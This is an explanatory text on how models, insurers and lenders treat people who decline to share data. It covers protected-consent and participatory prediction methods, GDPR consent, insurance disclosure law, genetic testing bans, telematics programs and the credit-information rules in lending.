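Here $Y$ is the true outcome and $L$ measures the prediction error. An upper limit on accuracy is unusual, but the first part of the rule is too weak without it. An insurer could train $g$ only on the records of non-disclosers, and $g$ would still predict 64,000 even though it takes only base features as input.

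Among models that obey the rule, the paper proves that none has a lower error than the following one, which it calls protected user consent. With squared error, it is

$$f_{\mathrm{PUC}}(b,a,z)=\begin{cases}\mathbb E[Y\mid b] & \text{if } a=0,\\ \mathbb E[Y\mid b,\,A=1,\,z] & \text{if } a=1.\end{cases}$$

People who decline to share get a prediction equal to the average for everyone with the same base features, whether or not those others shared. People who share get the best prediction based on everything they provided. Overall, this model is at least as accurate as one that ignores the optional feature, so an insurer's predictions can still improve.

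The formula protects people better than the rule does. If customers like the third one always cost 64,000, predictions of 24,000 and 104,000 are equally inaccurate, so both satisfy the rule. An operator who wants to protect people who withhold data should therefore adopt the formula rather than only check that the model is inaccurate enough.

Simpler remedies fail. Deleting the indicator for missing data does not help, because a flexible model can recognize the filled-in value. Giving non-disclosers the average of those who shared would predict 4,000 for the third customer, and Leemann and colleagues show in the extended version of their paper that this approach can be less accurate than ignoring the app. If the data are missing at random, however, not sharing provides no information beyond the base features, so an ideal ordinary model already makes the protected prediction.

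Protected consent also covers people who have no fitness data to share. They get the same average as those who refuse.

### Training a protected model

Leemann and colleagues get this result by changing the training data, so the method works with any kind of model. For every customer who shared the optional feature, they add a copy of the record with that field blank and the outcome unchanged. In New South Wales, the blank records now have costs of 3,000, 5,000 and 64,000, and a model trained on them will predict their average, 24,000, for a blank.

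With several optional features, each record needs a copy for every set of answers the customer could have left out. A record with $k$ shared features has $2^k$ versions, so the data grow quickly. In the experiments, the data became 2.2 times as large with two optional features and up to 7.9 times as large with five. A version that needs less computation draws records at random, with weight $2^k$, and then blanks each shared feature on a coin flip. The weights offset the coin flips, so every version appears equally often on average.

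The experiments used eight public datasets. Leemann and colleagues compared the predictions that three random forests (models that combine many decision trees) made for people who declined to share data. The table shows how often each model's predictions were favorable in three of the datasets.

| Prediction task | Missing feature | Base features only | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
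| Reoffending | Prior offenses | 51.2% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
| Diabetes | Glucose level | 60.3% | 45.2% | 61.2% |
| Colic in horses | Appearance of abdominal fluid | 6.4% | 1.2% | 7.0% |

When weekly working hours were missing, the unprotected model's income predictions averaged 18.8% below those from base features alone. This is the basis for the paper's claim that people who withhold data can get predictions almost 20% worse than their base data justify. On the insurance dataset, the gap was 5.2%.

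"Justify" here refers to what the base features predict, not what turned out to be true. In the reoffending data, the unprotected model treated non-disclosers worse than the model with base features only, but it was wrong about fewer of them (41.5% compared with 44.5%). Someone who cares only about accuracy will see no injustice in that, so the case for protection has to rest on consent.

The size of these gaps is weak evidence about real applicants. In six of the eight datasets, the researchers deleted values themselves and made the chance of deletion depend on the value, so missing values were informative by design. The other two datasets had naturally missing values, but they describe sick horses and a water treatment plant, where nobody had refused to share anything. The experiments show that models trained in the ordinary way learn to use missing values when they are informative, and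 that adding the extra records removes most or all of the effect.

### Who pays for the protection

Suppose an insurer's customers all have the same base features, but half will cost the insurer 800 each and half 1,200. Without further data, the insurer charges everyone 1,000 and breaks even. It then lets customers share data that reveal their cost, and protects those who decline by still charging them 1,000. The low-cost half share their data and pay 800. The high-cost half would pay 1,200 if they shared, so they decline and pay 1,000. The insurer now collects an average of 900 per customer but pays out 1,000, so it loses 100 per customer.

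A company that loses money when high-cost customers withhold their data can recover the loss by charging 1,200 to everyone who doesn't share. High-cost customers then gain nothing by withholding, since they pay 1,200 either way. But a low-cost customer who wants privacy also pays 1,200, which is 200 more than before the data existed and 400 more than if they shared.

Another remedy is to let sharing data lower a customer's price but never raise it. High-cost customers then pay 1,000 whether or not they share, so they have no reason to withhold their data. The insurer still collects 900 per customer.

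| Rule | Low-cost half pay | High-cost half pay | Insurer's result per customer | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's data count | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | no |
| Protected price for silence | 800 | 1,000 | −100 | yes |
| Silence costs 1,200 | 800 | 1,200 | 0 | no |
| Sharing can only lower the price | 800 | 1,000 | −100 | no |

Removing the incentive to hide data is therefore a different aim from removing the loss that hiding causes. The discount-only rule makes full disclosure safe for everyone, but the insurer still loses exactly as much as it did when customers hid data, even though it would know which customers it was undercharging.

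If customers who do not share data pay $s$ and low-cost customers who share pay $d$, the insurer breaks even only when $(s+d)/2=1{,}000$. With $s$ fixed at 1,000, $d$ must also be 1,000, so there can be no discount. The insurer would also break even by charging 900 to those who share and 1,100 to those who do not, but the second group would then pay 100 extra for privacy. A regulator who wants both a protected price and a real discount has to fund the discount from another source, such as the insurer's profits, taxes or other groups of customers.

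The loss shrinks if some low-cost customers also stay silent because they value privacy, since they forgo the discount. If they make up a tenth of all customers, 40% of customers pay 800 and 60% pay 1,000, so the insurer collects 920 on average and loses 80 per customer. To break even, it would have to charge silent customers about 1,133. The low-cost customers who value privacy, whom the protection is meant to help, would then pay about 333 more than they cost, and the extra would help cover the customers who are hiding high costs.

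An insurer that offers a discount for sharing data, then covers the loss by raising premiums for people who decline, can say that it had to raise them. But it could have avoided the loss by not offering the discount. Under Loi and colleagues' distinction, the increase therefore looks like a warning only if competitors were already attracting the low-cost customers.

### What the theorem on strategic sharing assumes

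Leemann and colleagues prove that their model remains optimal when customers share data only if it helps them. This is consistent with the same model losing money in the example, because the theorem fixes the base price, charged to customers who don't share, at $\mathbb E[Y\mid b]$. This is the average cost of everyone with the same base features, including those who share, and in the example it is 1,000. The theorem also assumes that every customer has the optional data, sees both premiums, and shares only if the premium with the data is no higher than the premium without.

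Under these conditions, protected consent has the lowest prediction error "among all predictors". This can only mean all predictors that keep the same price for people who withhold data, because the theorem takes that price as given. An insurer free to change it could predict 1,200 for the half who withhold data and cut its squared error on each of them from 40,000 to 0. If the law fixes an insurer's base price at this level, the theorem shows how best to price everyone else, but it does not show that the insurer can cover its costs.

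In the experiments with strategic withholding, protected models had lower error rates than models that did not use the optional feature, but the improvement was much smaller than for unprotected models. On the reoffending data, the error rate was 42.9% with base features only, 40.9% with the optional feature and protection, and 36.7% with the optional feature but no protection. Across the six datasets in this test, protected models achieved between roughly a tenth and a half of the unprotected models' improvement.

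In the extended version of their paper, Leemann and colleagues discuss whether withholding data should ever benefit a person, and object to rules under which sharing less can only make the outcome worse. They argue that such a rule must treat a missing value like the worst possible value, which in effect forces people to share, and that a decision-maker who wants this should make the feature mandatory. This objection directly challenges truthful classifiers, but it is weaker than it seems. The discount-only rule, which they analyze in the same appendix, also treats a missing value like the worst one, yet it harms nobody who withholds, because people with the worst value pay only the base price. A truthful rule can therefore treat people who withhold data generously if the decision-maker accepts the loss.

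### Telling people what they gain by sharing

People who decline to share data are easier to protect when users want an accurate answer more than a favorable one. In *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023), Joren, Nagpal and colleagues design medical models that use personal details from patients, who learn beforehand how much each detail should improve the prediction.

In one illustration, 101 people fall into four groups by age and sex. A general model that ignores both features makes 50 mistakes. A personalized model makes 24, all of them about older women, for whom the general model makes none. Both models are always right about younger men. If people can choose, older women and younger men keep their details private, the other two groups share theirs, and nobody gets a wrong prediction.

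A participatory system, as the paper calls it, has to meet two conditions. Each additional answer must lower the expected error for the people who give it. And people who share nothing must get predictions at least as good as those of the best general model $h_0$. If $R_g$ is the error rate for group $g$ and $\varnothing$ means no answers, the second condition is

$$R_g(f(\cdot,\varnothing))\le R_g(h_0)\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

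Joren and colleagues guarantee a minimum level of accuracy, whereas Leemann and colleagues set a maximum. A system that used a patient's refusal to share data to make a better diagnosis would meet the minimum but violate the rule against drawing inferences from missing data. A patient may well prefer the better diagnosis, but an insurance customer has reason to fear the same kind of inference.

To build such a system, Joren and colleagues train a pool of models that use different personal details, and assign each possible set of answers the model that works best for it. They then test on separate data whether each question reliably improves predictions, and drop those that don't. In one system for intensive care, patients with HIV who are 30 or older are told that giving their age should lower the error rate by 21.5 percentage points. For younger patients with HIV, the gain is zero, so there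 is no reason to ask them for it.

The order of the questions matters for informed consent. A system that lists all the options at once might show a gain of 3.7 points for reporting HIV status alone and 16.7 points for reporting both HIV status and age. A patient could conclude that reporting their age would gain them 13 points, but the 3.7 is an average over both age groups. Asking one question at a time avoids this mistake.

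On six clinical datasets, participatory systems that let people share some details and not others had the lowest error rates. For sleep apnea, the rate fell from 29.1% with an ordinary personalized model to 24.1%. Letting people opt out of the original personalized model lowered the rate only to 28.9%. The rest of the drop came from having more models to choose from, so that each group could be matched with a better one. The guarantee that sharing would not hurt people also failed in one case. On one of the two datasets about heart patients, one group did significantly worse by sharing than with the general model.

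The results also show that filling in missing details with guesses is a poor way to let people opt out. In the intensive care data, one personalized model had an error rate of 20.7% when patients reported their age and HIV status, and 29.4% when software guessed them.

These figures assume that patients share details whenever the system shows a gain. No patients took part, and the paper leaves it to future research to test how well people understand the numbers. The method also needs enough past cases in every group to estimate the gain, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of personal details.

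Joren and colleagues acknowledge that some people want an inaccurate prediction, such as patients whose estimated risk of organ failure affects their chance of a transplant. The high-cost insurance customers are in the same position. Telling them that sharing data will make their price more accurate gives them a reason to withhold it.

### What privacy law says about refusing

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) comes close to the principle that people should not be worse off for refusing to share data. Under Article 7, an organization that relies on consent must be able to show that the person gave it. Recital 42, an explanatory passage reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, states that consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". Article 7 also requires courts and regulators to consider whether a company makes a service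 conditional on consent to data use that the service does not need (text reprinted by DATUREX).

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. In a summary of its guidance on consent, EDPB (2026) says that consent is invalid if people "will endure negative consequences" for refusing, and that organizations need to show that people can refuse without detriment.

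If everyone used to pay 1,000, charging 1,200 to customers who decline to share data would be hard to defend by that standard. It is less clear whether a price of 1,000 is a detriment when customers who share pay 800. Those who decline still pay the old price, but a low-cost customer among them pays 200 more than they would after sharing.

A similar dispute concerns websites that ask users to accept targeted advertising or pay a fee. In an opinion on large online platforms, EDPB (2024) said that a free alternative without behavioral advertising would be an important factor in judging whether refusal causes a detriment. Alliance Digitale's *Feedback paper on the European Data Protection Boards stakeholders event* (2025) replied for the digital marketing industry that it is a "flawed premise" to regard the offer of a paid option as a detriment. Neither document concerns insurance premiums,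 but both arguments depend on the same choice of baseline.

The EU's detriment test applies only where the organization relies on consent. The regulation also allows other grounds, such as needing the data to carry out a contract. But that ground is not valid for health data under Article 9, so a health insurer could not rely on it for the fitness data.

California gives companies more room to charge higher prices to people who withhold data. The California Consumer Privacy Act bars businesses from discriminating against people who use their rights under the act, for instance by charging them more, but the same section allows a price difference that is reasonably related to the value of the person's data to the business. It also allows financial incentives for sharing data if people opt in and the terms are not unjust, unreasonable, coercive or usurious. Under the state's regulations, a business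 that cannot estimate the value of the data in good faith may not offer a price difference.

Consumers' rights under the act include seeing, correcting and deleting their data, and stopping its sale. The act gives them no general right to leave a question unanswered, so its ban on discrimination protects a customer who opts out of data sales more clearly than one who declines to use a fitness app. The act also exempts information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. This exemption includes much of what banks and insurers collect from their customers.

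## Non-disclosure in insurance

Privacy law protects people who decline to share data, but insurance law originally penalized them. Until 2013, anyone in Britain who applied for insurance had to volunteer every material fact, meaning anything that would affect a careful insurer's price or its decision to offer cover. A customer who didn't mention an old illness could lose a claim even if the insurer had never asked about illness. Few customers know which facts an insurer considers material, so honest people could break the rule without realizing it.

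For consumers, the UK Parliament's *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012* replaced this duty with one "to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation". The Law Commission, a public body that proposes changes to the law, recommended the reform. According to its *Consumer Insurance Law*, consumers no longer have to volunteer material facts, but they must take reasonable care to answer the insurer's questions fully and accurately. Whether they took reasonable care depends partly on how clear and specific the questions were, so an insurer that asks vague questions is more likely to bear the cost of an incomplete answer.

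Customers can safely stay silent about something the insurer never asked, but leaving something out of an answer may not be safe. According to CMS's *Consumer Insurance Act 2012* (2023), a law firm's guide, an incomplete statement can be a misrepresentation even if it is literally true. A driver who lists one accident when asked for all of them has stated nothing false, but may still have broken the duty to the insurer. In law, misrepresentation therefore includes some withholding as well as misreporting.

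### What an insurer can do about an omission

The insurer has a remedy only if the consumer failed to take reasonable care and the insurer can show that, given a full answer, it would have refused cover or offered different terms. The remedy depends on the consumer's state of mind and on what the insurer would have done.

| The omission was | With a full answer, the insurer would have | The insurer may now |
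|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | refused cover or changed the terms | cancel the contract, refuse all claims and usually keep the premiums |
| Careless | refused cover | cancel the contract and refuse all claims, but must return the premiums |
| Careless | added a condition, such as an exclusion | apply that condition |
| Careless | charged more | reduce the payout in proportion |

For example, if a customer paid 600 and would have been charged 800, the insurer pays 75% of the claim. The insurer must prove that an omission was deliberate or reckless. The Act makes this easier by presuming that consumers know a matter is relevant when the insurer asked a clear and specific question about it.

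These remedies change the incentive to withhold. In the lending examples, leaving a field blank cost nothing. An insurance customer who leaves something out gets a lower premium now but risks losing a payout later. Let $s$ be the yearly saving, $c$ the yearly chance of a claim, $L$ the payout lost if the insurer discovers the omission, and $q$ the chance that it does so when the customer claims. On average, hiding is profitable if

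$$s>c\,q\,L.$$

If an applicant saves 200 in premiums by hiding a fact, has a 2% chance of making a claim, and would lose a 50,000 payout if the insurer discovered the omission, the expected loss is $0.02\times q\times 50{,}000=1{,}000q$, where $q$ is the chance of discovery after a claim. Hiding the fact saves the applicant money on average only if $q$ is below 20%.

This assumes the insurer can prove intent. Suppose the customer passes the omission off as careless, and the honest premium was 800. The insurer then cuts the payout by only a quarter, or 12,500, and the customer gains on average by withholding the information unless the chance of discovery is above 80%. If the insurer can prove intent in half the cases it discovers, the customer's average loss on discovery is 31,250 and the threshold falls to 32%. An insurer that wants to deter withholding therefore gains a lot from asking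 questions that nobody could misunderstand.

Proportional reduction is hardly a penalty. If the premium with full disclosure were 1,000, equal to the expected payout, a customer who withheld information and paid 800 would have 80% of the cover. Even if the insurer were certain to discover the non-disclosure, the customer's expected loss of 200 would only cancel the saving on the premium. Because the rule takes back no more than the customer saved, it is fair to careless people but does little to deter anyone else.

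The calculation also leaves out people's reason for buying insurance. They would rather pay a small, certain amount than risk a large loss. Losing 50,000 may feel 500 times as bad as losing 200, although it is only 250 times as much. For someone who feels that way, hiding information is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. Others may never think about making a claim when they fill in the form.

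Insurers have a reason to wait until a customer claims before checking what that customer disclosed. If 2% of customers claim each year, checking only those customers takes one fiftieth as many investigations as checking everyone annually. But a customer who made an innocent mistake then learns of it when they most need the money.

### Where the law permits silence about genes

Genetic test results are the main exception to the duty to answer. Many countries let people withhold the results of tests that predict future disease, though the details differ by country.

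Australia has one of the newest and strictest rules. The Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) has barred life insurers from seeking or using genetic test results since October 8, 2026. Failing to disclose a result is not in itself a misrepresentation. The ban also covers whether someone has taken a test, plans to take one or has been advised to by a doctor, so insurers cannot treat the decision to get tested as evidence of risk. Cueto (2026), in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, reports penalties of up to 1.65 million Australian dollars.

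Australian insurers may still use a genetic test result that a customer volunteers without encouragement, but only with written consent and only if using it does not disadvantage the customer. They may also consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the customer or a blood relative, even if a genetic test contributed to the diagnosis.

The United Kingdom relies on a voluntary code between the government and the Association of British Insurers. According to the three-year review of the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), insurers may ask for only one predictive test result, for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance. In 2024, 93% of new life policies were below that limit. Insurers may ask for the results of diagnostic tests, which explain symptoms a person already has. They may also use a predictive result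 that an applicant volunteers if it offsets a bad family history.

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers health insurance but not life insurance (Progress Educational Trust, *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage*). Florida, however, bars life, disability and long-term care insurers from requesting or using genetic test results, according to the Florida Institute for Pediatric Rare Diseases' *Protecting Genetic Information in Insurance* (2026). The Idaho Department of Insurance lists disability income and long-term care insurance among the products covered by its state's protections. In comments on a proposed model law for life insurance, the American Society of Human Genetics supports extending protection to more types of insurance (ASHG, 2026).

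Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require someone to take a genetic test, or disclose the results of one, as a condition of a contract, including any kind of insurance contract. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the act in 2020.

| | Type of rule | Can a life insurer demand a predictive result? | Can it use a good result that a customer volunteers? |
|---|---|---|---|
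| United States | Federal law for health insurance, state laws for the rest | Yes, unless state law forbids it | Depends on the state |
| Canada | Criminal law, all insurance | No | With written consent |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary code | Only for Huntington's, above £500,000 | Yes, to offset family history |
| Australia | Statute, life insurance | No | With written consent, if it does not disadvantage the insured |

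Letting applicants volunteer good test results creates a risk of unraveling, even where nobody has to disclose bad ones. Suppose 100 applicants each have a parent with an inherited disease, and half of the applicants carry the gene. The insurer may ask about the parent's diagnosis and prices all 100 at the average risk. If ten have taken the test, the five with good results can disclose them and pay less. Carriers then make up 50 of the remaining 95, or 53%, so the average risk barely changes. If all 100 have taken the test, the 50 with good results disclose them and everyone left is a carrier. An insurer that uses past claims to set its price for applicants with an affected parent would then end up charging carriers their full cost, without using any result they withheld. The Australian ban does not appear to prevent this. In practice, carriers are protected because most people at risk have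 no test result to show.

### Whether people buy more insurance when they know their risk

Insurers' main objection to these bans is adverse selection, the loss they make when people who know they are at higher risk buy insurance at a price set for the average customer. *Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) measured this in long-term care insurance, which helps pay for nursing homes and care at home.

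One study examined people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable disorder that gradually destroys movement and thinking. Symptoms usually start between 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and a test available since 1993 identifies carriers with certainty. Only 5% to 10% of people at risk report taking it.

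For the general population, long-term care policies returned about 82 cents in benefits per dollar of premium, but a 40-year-old with a 50% risk of Huntington's disease could expect $2.40, and a known carrier almost $4. These buyers could also get a policy without lying. In the applications that Oster and colleagues reviewed, insurers asked whether a person had been diagnosed with Huntington's, but not about genetic risk or how their parents had died. Insurers typically requested records from doctors seen in the past 18 months, so an applicant could avoid discovery by never mentioning the risk to their doctor or by changing doctors early enough.

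About 10% of the general population owned long-term care insurance, compared with 25% of people at risk and close to 50% of those who had tested positive. The comparison with the general population is imperfect because that group was older, but older people are more likely to own this insurance, so the age difference should have narrowed the gap.

Cautious people may be more likely both to take a test and to buy insurance, so a second comparison looks only at people who had taken the test. Among them, insurance ownership was 30 percentage points higher for carriers than for non-carriers, and chance alone had decided who inherited the gene. Only 91 participants took the test during the study, however. The researchers had to infer the results from later symptoms or from what participants believed about their risk, and could do so for only 67 of them.

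Oster and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many such customers an insurer could bear. Suppose a share $h$ of the population know that they are carriers. Half of them buy insurance, compared with 10% of everyone else, and all pay the same premium. Benefits per dollar of premium are then

$$\frac{0.1(1-h)\times 0.82+0.5h\times 3.96}{0.1(1-h)+0.5h}.$$

At $h=0.1\%$, benefits rise from 82 cents to about 84. They reach a full dollar at about 1.2%, leaving nothing for administration.

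An insurer could respond by raising its price, but this would drive away ordinary customers, who already get back less than they pay. Oster and colleagues modeled a single insurer that sets the most profitable price. When high-risk people make up about 3% of the population, that insurer abruptly stops selling to ordinary customers and serves only high-risk ones, at their full cost. In 2009, only about 0.1% of people would have known they were at such high risk, even if everyone eligible for a relevant genetic test had taken it.

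Oster and colleagues therefore call bans on genetic information a potential "mixed blessing". Below the 3% threshold, customers as a group are better off when test results stay private. Above it, letting insurers see the results would help ordinary customers, who could buy insurance again, and would not hurt high-risk customers, who already pay their full cost.

The exact threshold depends on the model, and Huntington's is an extreme case. Few genetic tests predict disease with certainty, and a smaller increase in risk gives people less reason to buy insurance. But an earlier trial that Oster and colleagues cite found that people also bought more long-term care insurance after learning they had a higher risk of Alzheimer's.

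Supporters of the bans argue that fear of insurers keeps people from taking tests that could protect their health. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* describes the old rules as a "powerful disincentive" to testing. The evidence for this deterrent effect is weaker than the evidence for adverse selection. The UK review reports only anecdotes of people delaying predictive tests and includes a commitment to gather systematic evidence.

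British insurers worry about adverse selection because a life policy can run for 50 years on terms fixed at the start, so they cannot raise a price that turns out too low. Yet they have not applied to add another disease to the code in more than 20 years, and the review describes them as largely content. The £500,000 limit helps because it stops people who know they are at the highest risk from buying very large policies without disclosing it.

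On this evidence, a ban costs other customers little as long as few people hold strongly predictive results. The number who do could grow, since England plans to offer genomics to the whole population by the end of the decade. The number of predictive results reaching British insurers each year has already risen, from 1,410 in 2010 to 2,700 in 2024. Australia's law requires a review every five years, which is a sensible safeguard because the case for the law depends on how many people get tested.

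### Drivers who volunteer their data

Car insurers have offered discounts to encourage customers to share data. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied one of the first large programs of this kind, using records of more than a million drivers at a major US insurer between 2012 and 2016. The insurer invited new customers to plug a small device into their car for up to six months. It told them the device recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, but didn't tell them exactly how these would affect their price.

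Drivers who joined got an average discount of 4.6% on their first six months. At renewal, the insurer adjusted their price according to how they had driven, and most got a further discount. Drivers who declined paid the same basic price as those who joined.

Between 10% and 20% of new customers completed the program. In the six months after monitoring, they had 22% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. The fifth of monitored drivers with the best scores had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the fifth with the worst scores had 40% more. Those with the worst scores would have had a good reason to withhold their data, but many probably did not know how their driving would compare with other people's.

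During the program's two-month grace period, the insurer told drivers what discount to expect and let them quit without penalty. Quitting later brought the largest possible surcharge. About 27% of drivers who started the program did not finish it, and 97% of these dropped out during the grace period. Their claims were only 4% below those of drivers who had never joined, as one would expect if people with disappointing forecasts decided to withhold the rest of their data.

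Monitoring also changed how people drove. Jin and Vasserman compared each driver's claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored drivers to control for general trends. Drivers were about 30% safer while monitored. This improvement accounted for 64% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first six months. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to join. The 30% applies only to volunteers, who may find it easier than others to change their driving.

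At renewal, monitored drivers paid on average about 7% less than they would have without the program, and the discount continued after the device was removed. The NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study, reports that the company's profits also rose. In the example with customers who cost 800 and 1,200, an insurer that gave discounts for sharing and protected everyone else lost money. Here monitoring prevented accidents, which offset part of the cost of the discounts. The insurer also kept its data from competitors, and customers rarely switched. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer gave up 284 dollars a year by not taking better offers elsewhere. An insurer can therefore keep a safe driver it has identified without passing on the whole saving.

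Unraveling would have led all but the worst drivers to join the monitoring program. Jin and Vasserman give two reasons why it did not occur. The average driver would have needed $93 to accept monitoring, so many people declined because they valued privacy or were busy rather than because they drove dangerously. Competition also stopped the insurer from raising prices for people who declined, because they could have bought cheaper cover elsewhere.

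These conditions may not last. Monitored policies were under 4% of the market in 2014, but according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, nine of the ten largest US insurers now offer monitoring programs and a few smaller ones require them. If most competitors learn to attract safe drivers through monitoring, drivers who decline it will have fewer cheap alternatives.

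### A missing-data rule written into law

Many US car and home insurers also use credit records to set prices, since these help predict claims. State laws limit what an insurer may infer from a customer's lack of a credit record. The Louisiana Department of Insurance counts 28 states whose rules follow some form of the *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025), a template for state laws. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a group of state lawmakers, first adopted it in 2002 and readopted it in November 2025.

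Section 5(E) applies to "an absence of credit information or an inability to calculate an insurance score". An insurer may not consider either of these unless it does one of three things:

1. It treats the customer in another way that the state's insurance regulator has approved, after presenting information that the absence "relates to the risk for the insurer".
2. It treats the customer as having "neutral credit information, as defined by the insurer".
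3. It leaves credit out and uses only its other criteria.

Each option corresponds to a way of handling missing data. The neutral option is to impute a fixed value, like the lender's 60 for a missing score, but the insurer chooses that value. Suppose a third of customers have good credit and pay 700, a third have middling credit and pay 900, and a third have poor credit and pay 1,400. The insurer could call either the middle price of 900 or the average price of 1,000 neutral. Both seem to qualify, but people without a credit record pay 100 more if the insurer uses the average.

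Leaving credit out resembles the standard that Leemann and colleagues use, a model with only base features. But the wording does not stop an insurer from fitting a separate formula to the claims of people without credit records. Their limit on accuracy is meant to close this loophole.

The regulator-approved option works like a missing-value indicator. An insurer may charge people without a record more if it can show that they cost more to insure. They most need protection in that situation, so how much the rule protects them depends on the regulator. Counsel Stack's text of the North Dakota statute keeps all three options. Alaska is stricter. Insurers there may not consider the absence of credit history, according to a chart of state laws by the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

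The neutral option rewards omission under the test for truthful classifiers. In the example, a customer with poor credit would save 400 or 500 dollars by appearing to have no record. But the insurer gets the record from a credit bureau, so customers have little opportunity to hide it, and most missing records were not deliberately withheld. Lawmakers can therefore be generous to people without records, whereas the same generosity would invite abuse on a form that customers fill in themselves.

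One part of the model act does let customers choose what the insurer sees. An insurer must update a customer's credit information at least every 36 months, with some exceptions, but a customer can ask for an update at each annual renewal. Customers have a reason to ask if their credit has improved, and can keep quiet if it has worsened. The act allows insurers to limit this by checking more often.

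Other provisions of the act limit how insurers may treat bad or missing information. An insurer may not raise a price solely because someone has no credit card, but this ban is weak because it no longer applies once the insurer considers another independent factor. On written request, insurers must make reasonable exceptions for people whose credit suffered because of events such as serious illness, divorce, identity theft or the death of a close relative. Disclosure gets the customer a better price, but it means telling a car insurer about a divorce or an illness. The act covers personal car and home insurance and similar policies, not life, health or business insurance.

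### What outside records leave to hide

Automated underwriting, in which software assesses an applicant and sets the terms, can check an applicant's information against outside records, as lenders check credit history with credit bureaus. Jin and Vasserman write that car insurers already check age, vehicle and address against public and industry databases, and look up accidents, traffic violations and bankruptcies. A driver gains nothing by leaving out an accident that appears in these databases.

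Such checks make hiding less successful but do not necessarily discourage people from trying. Return to the customer who could save 200 a year, and suppose that the software catches an omission at the application stage with probability $a$. The insurer then simply charges the honest price. If the software misses it, the insurer may still discover it after a claim, with probability $b$. The expected gain from trying is

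$$(1-a)(200-1{,}000b).$$

Trying to withhold information is worthwhile whenever $b$ is below 20%, however good the software is, because an applicant caught early loses nothing. The omissions the software misses are also likely to involve facts that appear in no database, which makes them harder to discover later. An insurer that wants to deter attempts has to penalize them, for instance by refusing applicants whose answers contradict the records, but this would also punish honest people whose records contain errors.

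Outside records can also reveal information that an applicant has a right to withhold. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Life Insurance and Disability Income Insurance Cannot Use Genetic Test Results* explains that insurers may read medical records with an applicant's permission, and that these records can include genetic results the insurer is not allowed to use. A human underwriter can try to disregard a result, but if software reads the whole file and returns a single price, nobody can easily tell whether the result affected the price.

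Australia's 2026 law closes this gap in two ways. An insurer breaks the ban if it asks for a kind of information that includes protected genetic results, so it cannot request a complete medical file. The ban also applies whether or not a forbidden result changed the outcome of the assessment, so an insurer cannot defend itself by arguing that the software gave the result no weight. The effect on the customer matters only under the exception for volunteered results.

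Software may not need a genetic test result to predict illness. The UK review of 2026 notes that AI can make highly accurate health predictions from existing data, though it gives no figures, and asks how the law should protect such inferences. British insurers would not break the code merely by predicting illness from data it does not cover. The Australian definition of genetic testing is broader and includes analysing proteins, biomarkers or metabolites to predict a future disease. Read literally, this could include a heart-risk estimate based on cholesterol, though the government can make exclusions by regulation. It would not cover a prediction from shopping or prescription records.

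As records and predictions improve, withholding an answer on the form will conceal less. People can still avoid creating a record by not taking a genetic test or not telling a doctor about a family illness, as some applicants in Oster and colleagues' study could have done. Those who avoid the test may miss treatment as a result.

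## Non-disclosure in lending

Lenders in the United States usually buy a loan applicant's credit file from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' reports on what people owe and whether they pay on time. He, Huang and Zhou (2022) note in *Open Banking* that applicants consent to this whenever they apply for credit, so they cannot show only the good parts of the file. People can freeze their files to guard against identity theft, but a lender will normally ask an applicant to unfreeze the file before going further. Borrowers can therefore mostly hide only information that isn't in the file.

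### Debts and income that the file leaves out

US law does not require lenders to report loans to credit bureaus. For years, most companies offering "buy now, pay later" loans, which typically split a purchase into four payments over six weeks, did not report them. The earlier scorecard approves anyone with an estimated default risk below 10%. An applicant with a second score of 60 and reported debts at 30% of income has an estimated risk just under 10% and gets the loan. If unreported installments take another 10% of income, including them would have raised the estimate to 11.9%, and the lender would have refused.

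Silence about such debts becomes misreporting if the form asks for all debts and the applicant signs an incomplete list as complete.

Buy now, pay later loans have become more visible to lenders since 2025. Affirm, a large US provider, began reporting all its loans to the credit bureau Experian in April of that year and to TransUnion in May. In June, FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, announced new versions that take such loans into account. But lenders often keep using old versions of a score for years, and borrowers who want to keep a debt off their file can still choose a provider that doesn't report.

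Credit files do not show income, so lenders ask for it and may check the answer against payslips or tax returns. Applicants mostly gain by overstating their income, which is misreporting, but they can also give a true figure and withhold a fact that makes it misleading, such as that their job ends next month. Under Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may ask whether income comes from alimony or child support only if it tells applicants that they need not reveal such income unless they want it to count. Since this income can only help an application, the rule gives applicants no reason to hide it.

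Bank transactions reveal much of what an applicant's file omits. He et al. quote a lender who checks them for repeated gambling and other expensive loans. Installments on unreported debts also appear, unless the applicant pays them from another account and doesn't share it with the lender.

### Why a thin file is usually innocent

A thin credit file has few entries or none. It typically belongs to someone who is young, has recently immigrated, or pays with cash and debit cards. Creating one on purpose would mean avoiding ordinary credit for years, for little reward, because lenders rarely treat thin files well. Some people with thin files have borrowed before. Most bad marks leave a US file after seven years, so a person who defaulted long ago and has not borrowed since can look like a newcomer, as can someone who borrows only from lenders that don't report to credit bureaus.

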